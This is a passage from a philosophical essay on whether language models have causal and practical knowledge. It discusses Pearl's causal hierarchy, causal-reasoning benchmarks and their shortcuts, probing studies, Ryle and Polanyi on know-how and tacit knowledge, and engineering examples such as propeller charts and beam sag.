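where $pa_i$ are the values of its direct causes within the model and $u_i$ stands for influences from outside. To intervene on a variable is to replace its rule with a fixed value and leave the other rules alone. This is what happens in a randomised trial, where a coin toss decides who gets the drug instead of a doctor's judgement, and *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) describes the *do* expression as a model of exactly such an experiment.

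An invented example shows how much seeing and doing can differ. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients are severely ill and the other 500 mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

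The treatment helps severe cases and mild cases, yet treated patients recover less often overall, because doctors gave it mostly to people who were already likely to do badly. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and recovery. To find out what would happen if doctors treated everyone, we use the recovery rate within each group but weight the groups by their share of *all* patients:

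$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z),$$

where *x* is the treatment, *y* is recovery and *z* is severity. Treating everyone gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. Treating no one gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. The observed rates come from the same formula with $P(z \mid x)$ in place of $P(z)$, which weights the groups by their share of the treated or untreated patients instead.

This adjustment is right only if the story about the doctors is true. The same table could arise if a coin toss decided who got the treatment and *z* were a complication that developed afterwards, in 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. The treatment would then cause the complication, and treating everyone would produce a recovery rate of 58%, against 70% for treating no one. The table doesn't show whether *z* came before the treatment or resulted from it, and without knowing that, one can't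 tell whether the treatment helps patients or harms them.

Counterfactual questions are harder still. In the original story, would a patient with a mild case who received the treatment and recovered have recovered without it? In every 100 mild cases, the treatment might help 10 people and harm no one, so 80 of the 90 who recover with treatment (89%) would have recovered anyway. Or it might help 20 people and prevent the recovery of 10 others, so only 70 of the 90 (78%) would have recovered anyway. Even a perfect trial of the treatment couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because both predict recovery rates of 90% with treatment and 80% without.

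### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. Write $L_i(M)$ for everything that holds at level *i* in a structural causal model *M*. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) sets out the theorem, a higher level *j* "collapses" to a lower level *i* for a model *M\** if

$$L_i(M) = L_i(M^*) \;\Rightarrow\; L_j(M) = L_j(M^*) \quad \text{for every model } M.$$

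In other words, any model that agrees with *M\** at the lower level must also agree with it at the higher one. The theorem is that the models for which this happens have measure zero, so a causal model picked at random would have zero probability of being one of them. Complete knowledge of which things go together therefore almost never settles what an action would do, and complete knowledge of what actions do almost never settles what would have happened otherwise. More data or computing power doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in the data.

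If a language model learns only associations in text, the theorem would seem to confine it to the lowest level. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers impossible for systems that learn only associations.

But the theorem concerns inference without further assumptions. If we assume that severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, we can use the adjustment formula to calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues devote the second half of their chapter to inferences of this kind. The theorem also applies to humans, so a statistician with only the table of 1,000 patients faces the same limit as a machine.

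Language models learn from reports of interventions as well as from tables of patients. One such report might say that researchers gave some feverish adults aspirin and others a placebo, and that the temperatures of those who took aspirin fell further. A network may learn this by the same statistical method as any other sentence, but the sentence still contains information about what aspirin does when people take it. Reading the trial report instead of running the trial doesn't reduce its results to mere correlations.

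### Causal parrots

Defenders of the correlation argument can accept all this and still say that the causal knowledge belongs to the people who wrote the text. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) develop this idea formally in *Causal Parrots*. They define a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables include causal facts about other models. For example, the fact that aspirin lowers fever helps determine what people write about aspirin. A network that learns which words follow a question about aspirin and fever has therefore learned a correlation between the question and a correct causal statement. They conjecture that language models succeed at causal inference only by reciting causal facts learned in this way. Their tests suggested that the models of 2023 were parrots, and "weak" ones.

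Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further in holding that models do not track causal structure at all, however large they become. The parrot thesis is more careful, because it explains why models often get causal questions right. It is also easier to test, because if models are parrots, they should do badly on causal structures that nobody has described.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, built situations of this kind. They trained a small network to imitate an expert who faced a new system of five linked variables, A to E, in each round. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched the others, then used what it had found to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The network itself never acted during training, and in every system it saw, D had no direct or indirect effect on E. The researchers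 then let it act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, discovered the link and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of any of four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations.

So the network had passively learned a *method* for finding causes, which it could apply to a cause it had never encountered. In another test, only five of ten variables mattered in any round, and the network experimented on the relevant ones even when it had never seen that combination.

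Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In each episode, a hidden rule determined whether colour, shape or texture mattered, and the model had to find out which by changing objects and observing the results. The prompt contained four worked episodes covering only two of the three features. Chinchilla could then solve episodes about the third, but only if the worked episodes included explanations or reasoning.

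These results contradict the strong claim that learning from text can't produce anything that carries over to new causes. As Lampinen and colleagues write, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." The results also count against Goddu and colleagues' view that no amount of prediction could supply the idea of one thing making another happen, although Goddu could reply that using a procedure for finding causes doesn't require having that idea. But the systems were small, the researchers had selected good prompts for Chinchilla, and the five-variable network had to be able to act on a new system, not just observe it. A chatbot without tools can't act on a new drug in this way, though one that can run simulations or propose laboratory tests is in a better position.

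For familiar facts, the parrot thesis may still be correct. A model asked whether aspirin lowers fever probably recalls the answer, since it doesn't need to work anything out. But people who learned this from a leaflet also recall it, and reciting a causal fact learned from a reliable source is compatible with knowing it.

### Early benchmarks

Much of the evidence about causal reasoning comes from benchmarks, which have become less reliable over time. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other in 97% of the pairs in a standard collection. They gave the model only the variables' names, without measurements, so it was relying on information from its training text. They also found signs that it had memorised part of the collection.

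Other researchers tried to remove the help that names give. Corr2Cause, also from 2023, described correlations among abstract variables and asked whether a causal claim followed. All 17 models tested did little better than guessing. Training on similar questions raised the scores, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

CLadder, from the same year, is a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels and computes the correct answers. Each question describes a causal structure and some probabilities, then asks, for example, whether a treatment increases the chance of recovery. GPT-4 initially got about 62% right, or 70% when a prompt led it through the steps of a causal analysis. Reasoning models now regularly exceed 90%.

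### What a high score shows

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that this improvement reflects causal reasoning. They found that one can answer many CLadder questions about treatment effects by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. A random forest, a simple statistical model made of many decision trees, reached 87% accuracy using superficial features like these. Four open language models that started between 52% and 64% all passed 80% after training on 2,000 examples, and 94% after 16,000. The smallest improved at about the same rate as the largest, as one would expect if they were learning simple patterns. Copies of CLadder's questions have been online since 2023, so newer models may have learned the patterns from them.

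When the researchers then removed the background conditions and the description of the causal structure from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even when the questions lacked information needed to calculate the answer, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Yet small changes could matter far more, as when GPT-5.2 went from always answering one question correctly to almost always getting it wrong after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

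Models' success after the causal structure is deleted is weaker evidence against causal reasoning than their success without the necessary probabilities. Someone who sees two recovery rates and no mention of a confounder may reasonably compare them, and in CLadder this usually gives the right answer. The first result therefore shows that the benchmark seldom requires a causal analysis, but it doesn't show what models do when a problem requires one. The second result is stronger evidence because no legitimate method could have produced the right answers without those probabilities.

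Models that did well on CLadder scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions about abstract variables, where guessing would give 50%. The random forest, which had learned only from CLadder, scored 79.1%. These results undermine CLadder as evidence of a general ability. They are less convincing as a measure of what the models can do, because a model that has to answer in a single word can't work through the problem first, and this can make a large difference to its score.

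Other recent results fall between these extremes. On the counterfactual questions in *METER* (2026), people averaged 91.0%. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-Thinking scored 72.5%, its non-reasoning counterpart 66.3% and the older GPT-4o 69.0%. None of these three models is among the current leaders. People, too, did slightly worse on counterfactuals than on interventions (92.8%) or identifying causes (95.8%).

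*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also describes models as strong on reasoning benchmarks but brittle on counterfactual questions. The paper introduces a consistency check that needs no answer key, and reports that discarding answers that failed it improved performance in several families of models. This suggests that the models could often produce a better answer than the one they would have given without the check.

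The table of 1,000 patients would make a better test than most of CLadder's questions, because comparing the overall rates gives the wrong answer. A tester could present the table with both stories, one in which doctors treat the sicker patients and one in which the treatment causes a complication. A model that adjusts in the first case but not the second must have used the causal structure, since the numbers are the same. Testers should also vary the figures and the setting, because textbooks are full of similar examples.

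### Kepler or Newton?

A network can predict well without representing the causes of what it predicts. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him say where a planet would be but not why it went there. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law covers falling apples and tides. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits, with its accurate positions and nonsensical force laws, had not made the step from Kepler to Newton. Their procedure could have found the right law, because it did so when they applied it to a simple model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

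They ran a smaller test on three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times, along with an unlabelled number for 10 of them, and had to fill in the rest. The numbers were the strength of the gravitational force on the planet. Within one solar system the masses don't change, so anyone who guessed this could have multiplied one known force by the square of the planet's distance from its sun, then divided the result by the squared distance at each of the other times. Most of the models' predictions were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but they didn't recognise that it applied here. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

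In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the transformer's failure to choices in its design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and an untrained network represents neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the network's internal map of space was too rough to compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't compound.

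When the network was given a planet's last 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of Kepler's ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and Newton's force less well, with an R² of about 0.9. When it was given only the last two positions, the results reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse but enough to work out where a force will take the planet next.

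The network that represented ellipses made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. Training for predictive accuracy alone would therefore favour it. The difference should appear under an intervention, such as a passing star knocking a planet onto a new path. A network that continued the old ellipse would then predict the wrong path, while one that computed forces could adjust within two steps.

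So a transformer can learn to represent the cause of a motion. But Liu and colleagues chose the two-step window because they already knew the form of Newton's theory, and they found a force with their probes only because they knew to look for one. Researchers altered the board represented in Othello-GPT to check whether the network relied on it, but Liu and colleagues didn't do the same with the force.

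### Learning a principle

Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding a network might have, each tied to a kind of internal structure. Conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that responds to the same thing in many forms. For example, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. State-of-the-world understanding links such features to represent facts, and can track facts as they change. Principled understanding replaces a collection of separate facts with a rule that generates them.

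Their main example of a principle is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 comes to 13. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on some of the possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others, so it had evidently memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It turned by one angle and then the other, and gave each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

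$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *k* takes five different values. Each cosine is largest when *c* is the correct sum. A single cosine gives the neighbouring numbers almost the same score, but the five together single out the right one. The change happened only when training also penalised large weights, which made it costly for the network to keep its memorised answers once it had the rule.

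Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it unifies many facts under a true principle and extends to new cases. One can object that a pocket calculator also applies a general rule for addition but understands nothing. The network learned its rule without a programmer's help, but it is not obvious that the way a system acquires a rule makes the difference between applying it and understanding it. Mathematical facts also do not cause one another, so the addition example bears more on explanation in general than on causal explanation.

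They are cautious about full-sized models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, with memorised text, rough shortcuts and general rules all contributing to the same answer. Researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit that followed the logic correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to how plausible the sentences sounded could override it. When Merullo and colleagues removed weights that mattered only for particular inputs, models became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason. A model may therefore store "aspirin lowers fever" separately from anything it could use to explain the fact.

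Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish crystallized understanding, which a network acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which would let it find a new principle while working on a problem. They saw little of the fluid kind, and pointed to models' difficulties with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. That assessment is out of date, because scores on the second version of the test have risen sharply since mid-2025. Current models can evidently find new rules in puzzles of this sort, whatever mixture of mechanisms they use.

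### Does knowledge need an explanation?

Doctors in 1950 had excellent grounds for expecting aspirin to lower fever. Bayer had been selling it since 1899, and doctors had given it to enormous numbers of feverish patients. It would be very strange to say that they only had an opinion that it worked. But if Socrates was right that knowing something requires reasoning out its cause, hardly anyone knew that aspirin lowers fever until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins.

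The requirement also leads to a regress. To know that aspirin lowers fever, one would have to know that it blocks cyclooxygenase. To know that, one would have to know why it does, and so on down to physics, where explanations end. Aristotle saw the problem and held that people grasp the first principles of a science in some other way. A simpler answer is that people can know a fact from observation or testimony and learn its explanation later, if at all.

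Aristotle may not have meant to deny this. His word *epistēmē* is usually translated as "knowledge", but in the *Posterior Analytics* it means something more demanding, and Jonathan Barnes's revised translation uses "understanding". On that reading, he claims that understanding a fact requires grasping its cause, which is much more plausible than the same claim about knowledge. The *Meno*'s demand for a causal explanation also makes sense if its purpose is to make beliefs stable. Someone who believes something about aspirin because a friend said it may drop the belief when another friend disagrees. Either a causal explanation or two good trials would make the belief more stable.

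"Aspirin lowers fever" is itself a causal claim. Someone who believed only that people who take aspirin tend to have lower temperatures afterwards would believe something weaker, which could be true of a useless drug that people took when their fevers were about to break. Knowing the causal claim therefore requires some grasp of the difference between what tends to follow taking a drug and what the drug causes, and evidence about what it causes. It doesn't require any knowledge of prostaglandins. A model meets the first requirement if its answers distinguish the two kinds of claim, for instance by saying that the 1,000 patients' overall recovery rates don't settle whether the treatment works. It can meet the second by relying on randomised trials.

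The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing why something is so, which a person can learn by being told, from understanding why, which involves being able to draw the right conclusions about similar cases. A patient whose doctor tells him that aspirin works by blocking an enzyme can repeat the explanation, but he couldn't say whether the drug would help with heatstroke. Understanding also comes in degrees, and a pharmacologist has a better understanding of why aspirin works than a medical student does.

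Any leading model can recite the mechanism, which is in pharmacology textbooks, so a recitation shows little. The question about heatstroke is a better test, but textbooks answer that too. A tester could instead invent an animal whose cells make a different fever signal without cyclooxygenase, and ask whether aspirin would lower its temperature during an infection. The mechanism implies that aspirin wouldn't, at least by the usual route, and that a drug blocking production of the other signal should. A model that still recommended aspirin would have failed to apply the mechanism it can recite, but it could know that aspirin lowers fever in people.

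## Everyday know-how and engineering knowledge

A model that can recite how aspirin works, but can't predict what the drug would do in an unfamiliar animal, resembles the stupid chess player imagined in Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). A clever opponent tells him every rule and maxim the opponent can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to follow it. Ryle concluded that know-how, the ability to do something well, is not a matter of knowing facts.

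He supported this with a regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always meant considering some truth first and then acting on it.

1. To make an intelligent move, a chess player must first consider a maxim, such as "develop your knights early".
2. But a player can be stupid about maxims too, for instance by choosing one that doesn't suit the position.
3. So to consider the right maxim, he must first consider another truth, about which maxims suit which positions.
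4. The same applies to that truth, so he never gets to move.

People do make intelligent moves, so Ryle inferred that intelligence can lie in how someone acts, without a separate act of thinking beforehand. He thought rules were mainly useful to learners and called them "banisters for toddlers".

Ryle also argued that knowing a fact takes some know-how. A man might recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but be unable to work out how far Oxford is from Nettlebed when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley. He has what Ryle called "museum-possession" of the fact but not "workshop-possession". Someone with workshop-possession of the aspirin claim would realise that a normal temperature two hours after a dose doesn't prove that the infection has gone. Slocum and colleagues were testing for much the same thing when they checked whether models used an implanted claim in tasks that never mentioned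 it.

### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people can use a fact without considering it, contrary to what Ryle's regress assumes. Someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing shows that she knows the door opens that way, but she needn't think about it. Know-how could then be factual knowledge that people apply automatically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, some scholars think Ryle only meant to deny that thinking must come before acting. The encyclopedia's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* argues more generally that the recent debate misappropriates him.

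In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that know-how is a kind of knowing that. Part of their case is grammatical. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question "Where could I find one?" "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same structure, so it should be true if she knows a fact that answers "How could I make pasta?", and one recipe is enough. On their view, S knows how to do something if and only if, for some way *w* of doing it, S knows that *w* is a way for S to do it.

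A swimming lesson seems to refute this view. The instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells you that you could swim that way too. You believe her, so you now know of a way to swim that it is a way for you to swim, but you still don't know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that you have to think of that way of swimming *practically*, and not just as what that swimmer is doing. Critics suspect that nobody can explain what this means without mentioning know-how. Carlotta Pavese tries to explain it by comparing a practical way of thinking to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system can already perform. The grammatical evidence for the view is also weaker outside English. Russian, for example, has a separate verb for knowing how to do something, and that verb can't introduce a fact or a question.

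The debate supplies a useful distinction between knowing how *one* could do something and knowing how to do it *oneself*. A chatbot knows how a nurse can treat a fever, in the sense that it can describe the steps, but it cannot give anyone a tablet. It can, however, write a computer program itself.

Both sides also agree that reliable success isn't enough for know-how. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie smokes to annoy Joe, and it always works. But Joe hates the way she taps on the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing, and doesn't mind the smoke. Susie therefore doesn't know how to annoy Joe, even though she succeeds whenever she tries.

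### Why some knowledge goes unspoken

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". You can pick out a friend's face among thousands without knowing how you do it. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, sets out Polanyi's explanation. People rely on many details to attend to a whole, and they lose the whole if they switch their attention to the details. If you repeat a word over and over and listen to the sounds, it stops meaning anything. A tightrope walker who watches her feet is likely to fall. People skilled with a tool also rely on details this way, so a blind man with a cane attends to the pavement at its tip and not to the pressure in his palm. Polanyi called this "indwelling".

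The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent much of his career among gravitational-wave physicists, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. One kind, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because it is a trade secret or because they don't realise a detail matters.

Somatic tacit knowledge has to do with the limits and abilities of human bodies. Polanyi's rule for staying upright on a bicycle is to steer, for a given lean, along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The rule is correct, but no cyclist has time to use it. Collins remarks that on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, we would tip over slowly enough to ride by consulting a booklet.

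Collective tacit knowledge, such as knowing what currently counts as rude or funny in a language, belongs to a community. People keep it up to date by living among speakers. Collins thinks nobody can yet specify how they do this, so nobody can build it into a machine.

Written records can leave out facts that a process depends on, as the US nuclear weapons agency found when it tried to resume making Fogbank, a classified material used in warheads, after a gap of about 25 years. The agency still had records of the process, but nearly all the staff who had done the work had retired or left, and it no longer knew how to make the material. Los Alamos later traced part of the trouble to an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The old process had depended on the impurity without anyone realising it, and modern purification removed it. A language model trained on every document in the archive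 would have had the same problem, because nobody had recorded that the process needed the impurity.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins confuses knowledge with what it is about. A physicist can explain how a bicycle stays up, but this doesn't make the *cyclist's* knowledge explicit. The objection seems right, and it applies to networks too. A researcher who works out what rule a network follows has not shown that the network could state it.

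### What engineers know

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, found that engineering knowledge is partly tacit, like everyday know-how, even though engineers write much of it down and calculate with it. His book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) draws on case studies from American aviation.

One concerns the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford from 1916 to 1926. Aircraft designers had to match a propeller to an engine and an airframe, and the theories of the time weren't accurate enough to help. Durand and Lesley began with 48 model propellers, three feet across, which differed systematically in features such as pitch and blade width. They ran each one in a wind tunnel and measured its efficiency

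$$\eta = \frac{TV}{P}$$

at different values of the ratio

$$J = \frac{V}{nD},$$

where *T* is the thrust, *V* the airspeed, *P* the power that the engine supplies, *n* the number of turns per second and *D* the diameter. Propellers of the same shape have roughly the same efficiency at the same *J*, whatever their size, so a designer could use figures from a small model to choose a full-size propeller. Durand and Lesley later tested full-size propellers in flight to find out how far designers could trust the models.

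Designers could use these charts to predict how a propeller would perform before anyone built it, without a theory that explained the numbers. That is close to what Paul calls instrumental knowledge. But they did have a little theory, the reasoning that identified *J* as the ratio to hold constant. Without it, they could not have applied the 48 sets of measurements on three-foot propellers to anything else.

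Vincenti gives a stranger example, the Davis wing. In 1937 the inventor David Davis persuaded the aircraft maker Consolidated to consider a wing profile he had derived by a secretive mathematical method with no sound basis in aerodynamics. Wind-tunnel tests at Caltech showed surprisingly low drag, and Consolidated used the wing on the B-24 bomber. Before the tests, Davis's belief in his wing was at best true by luck. The tests gave Consolidated a good reason to use it, though nobody at the time could explain the result.

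Tacit knowledge can also become explicit. At the end of the First World War, pilots could tell whether an aeroplane handled well, but engineers couldn't specify what made it handle well. By 1943 engineers had turned much of the pilots' feel into requirements that a designer could meet, such as how hard the pilot must pull on the stick for each unit of acceleration. They did this by fitting aircraft with instruments and comparing the readings with what pilots said.

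### A beam outside the table

A builder can choose floor joists by looking up the width of the room in a span table and reading off a timber size. Suppose the table gives a joist size for a 3-metre room but ends soon after that, and a customer wants a 6-metre room.

Beam theory supplies an answer. Take a beam of length *L* that rests on a support at each end and carries a load *w* on every metre. Each support pushes up with half the total load, *wL*/2. Seen from the middle of the beam, this push acts at a distance of *L*/2. The load on that half of the beam is also *wL*/2, and it acts the other way at an average distance of *L*/4. The bending moment in the middle, which measures how strongly the load is bending the beam there, is therefore

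$$M = \frac{wL}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{2} - \frac{wL}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{4} = \frac{wL^2}{8}.$$

The greatest bending stress σ and the sag δ in the middle are

$$\sigma = \frac{M}{Z} = \frac{wL^2}{8Z}, \qquad \delta = \frac{5wL^4}{384EI},$$

where *Z* and *I* depend on the size and shape of the cross-section and *E* is the stiffness of the material. Put 2*L* in place of *L* and leave everything else alone. Since (2*L*)² = 4*L*² and (2*L*)⁴ = 16*L*⁴, the stress is multiplied by 4 and the sag by 16. The fourth power is less mysterious than it looks. Four times the bending moment makes the beam curve four times as sharply, and a given curve dips four times as far over twice the length.

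For a hypothetical joist 50 mm wide and 200 mm deep, with *E* at 9,000 newtons per square millimetre and a load of 900 newtons per metre, the sag is about 3 mm over 3 metres and 51 mm over 6 metres. A common limit is 1/360 of the span, or 17 mm over 6 metres. If the builder doubled the number of joists to match the doubled span, each would carry half the load but still sag by 25 mm. Doubling the depth works much better, because *Z* grows with the square of the depth and *I* with the cube. The stress is then the same as it was over 3 metres, and the sag is about 6 mm, which is the same fraction of the span. These answers, none of which is in the table, are about interventions in Pearl's sense.

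The contrast with the builder is only partial. Engineers find *E* by bending pieces of timber and measuring them, so the calculation depends on test data, as the propeller charts did. The formula for sag also assumes that the ends of the beam are free to tilt. If the walls grip them rigidly, the sag is only a fifth as large. A very deep, thin joist can twist sideways, which neither formula covers. Modern span tables come from such calculations, so the builder relies on beam theory indirectly, much as a patient who reads an aspirin leaflet relies on the trials.

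### Catching a ball without equations

In *On Tribal Knowledge, LLMs and Computational Knowledge in Engineering* (2024), the entrepreneur Lin Kayser argues that language models are on the builder's side of this divide and can't leave it. People catch a thrown ball without solving the equations of its flight. They have learned from many examples, and the right answer just comes to them. Kayser calls this "tribal knowledge" and contrasts it with "computational knowledge", a set of explicit rules from which one can calculate new answers without more examples. His argument runs roughly as follows:

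1. A language model learns from examples and predicts what an answer would look like.
2. So it has only tribal knowledge, even when its examples include the written results of calculations.
3. Tribal knowledge is unreliable for unusual cases, which have few examples.
4. Engineers design things that nobody has built before.
5. So engineering needs explicit rules that a computer can run, and a language model can't replace them.

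Kayser has an interest in this conclusion, since he co-founded LEAP 71, which makes this kind of software, and he ends the essay by hoping that engineers will join the effort. In 2024, however, the company test-fired a small rocket engine that its software had designed, and it reports that the engine worked on the first attempt.

The ball is a less helpful example than it seems. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out how a fielder could get to the right place without predicting where the ball will land. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball is in the air for a time *T* and moves horizontally at speed $v_x$. At time *t* its height is $\tfrac{g}{2}\,t(T-t)$, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is $v_x(T-t)$. For someone standing at the landing point, the angle α at which they look up at the ball satisfies

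$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{g}{2}\,t(T-t)}{v_x(T-t)} = \frac{g}{2v_x}\,t,$$

so tan α rises at a steady rate. A fielder who sees it speeding up should run back, and one who sees it slowing down should run forward. This is a general method, and it works for throws the fielder has never seen. It is no use for designing a catapult, or for saying where the ball would land on the moon. The absence of equations in someone's head therefore doesn't mean that they only have remembered examples, and the better question is how far the method carries.

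Kayser also concedes that human engineers fall short of his ideal. He complains that most engineering knowledge is in the heads of a few experts, who have written tables full of unexplained numbers, often without units. He thinks software should fix this problem, which he suspects is why engineers apply such generous safety factors. Vincenti's cases suggest that he is partly right. Users can't tell where an unexplained table stops applying, but a table with a known origin and range, like Durand and Lesley's, is good engineering knowledge.

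### Models that run the calculation

Kayser's second step is out of date because it describes a network that answers immediately, whereas current models can write out a derivation or write a program and run it. For the 6-metre floor, a model can put the numbers into the formulas with a few lines of code, and the code will do the arithmetic correctly regardless of what the network would have answered without it. For harder shapes, engineers use finite element analysis, which divides an object into many small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together.

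In 2025, Nayantara Mudur and colleagues tested models with a benchmark called FEABench. A model had to read a description of a physics or engineering problem and set it up in a commercial simulation program. With the best strategy, 88% of the commands the model wrote ran. But commands that run can still set up the wrong problem, and correct final answers were much rarer.

Toby Simonds, also in 2025, connected models to a simulator of rocket flights and asked them to design a rocket that would reach a given altitude and, in a harder task, one that would land at a chosen spot. The leading models had good basic knowledge and made reasonable first designs, but they had trouble improving those designs after seeing the simulated flights, and their results levelled off below those of human experts. Simonds then trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, by rewarding it for designs that did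 well in the simulator. It beat both the leading models and the experts. The result fits Ryle's distinction between knowing the maxims of a skill and having practised it, since only the small model had been trained in the simulator.

The same year, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests keep the ones that help. AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also sped up a key calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23% and simplified an arithmetic circuit in a planned chip.

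These results refute the claim that a system built on a language model can have only tribal knowledge. They also support part of what Kayser wanted, because in each case explicit calculation or testing separates good designs from bad ones. However, a rocket that flies well in a simulator may not fly well in reality if the simulator is inaccurate. All three results are from 2025, when models were much worse at programming than they are now, so the failures in particular are poor evidence about current systems.

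A simulation can't choose which problem to simulate, so someone has to judge whether the joists in an old house are free to tilt at the ends or built firmly into the wall. A wrong choice changes the sag by a factor of five without producing an error message. SINTEF's *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?* asks whether an engineer could trace a model's mathematics to a published standard and defend it in a design review. It helps if the model runs code, because a reviewer can then read the program and find the assumption.

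A tester can check whether a model understands the beam formulas or just remembers "4 and 16" by changing the loading. If the load is a single piano in the middle of the room, doubling the span multiplies the stress by 2 and the sag by 8. A model that still answers 4 and 16 is repeating remembered figures without understanding the formulas.

### The craftsman in reverse

A language model is more like the opposite of the traditional craftsman, who can do the job but can't explain it. The model can explain beam theory, list the grades of timber and describe how to plane a board, but it has never worked with wood. Most of what it has learned came from what people wrote down, so it has a great deal of theory but only those parts of practice that somebody thought worth describing.

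Programming is the main exception, because its material is text, which a model can work on directly. Ryle distinguished drill, which produces blind habits such as a circus seal's tricks, from training, which produces skill. A recruit who learns to read maps becomes "a judge of his own performance" and can find and correct his mistakes. A model that runs its beam program, detects that the floor bends upwards and finds the sign error behaves more like the recruit than the seal.

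Collins and his colleagues think that the written record leaves out more than manual skill. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to a 2014 study of how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper in their field. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge built up by talking to one another. A model learns from written discourse, so it would have to judge the paper without those conversations. In *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge*, Collins, Thorne, Newbury and Evans (2026) sort models' failures into 13 kinds. Three involve a lack of reflexivity, four involve how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. They attribute the failures mainly to where models get their information.

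This explains well why a model might take a crank's paper too seriously, but the limit may not be permanent. Some expert conversation ends up in recordings and transcripts, and a company could give a model access to its meetings. Collins would answer that access to conversation isn't enough. He argued in 2024 that human intelligence belongs to societies, not individuals, and that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society. How much this matters depends on the question. Someone trying to make Fogbank from the records would miss a great deal, but doctors have tested aspirin's effect on fever in trials and published the results, so a reader misses little by never talking to a pharmacologist.

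### Do networks have tacit knowledge?

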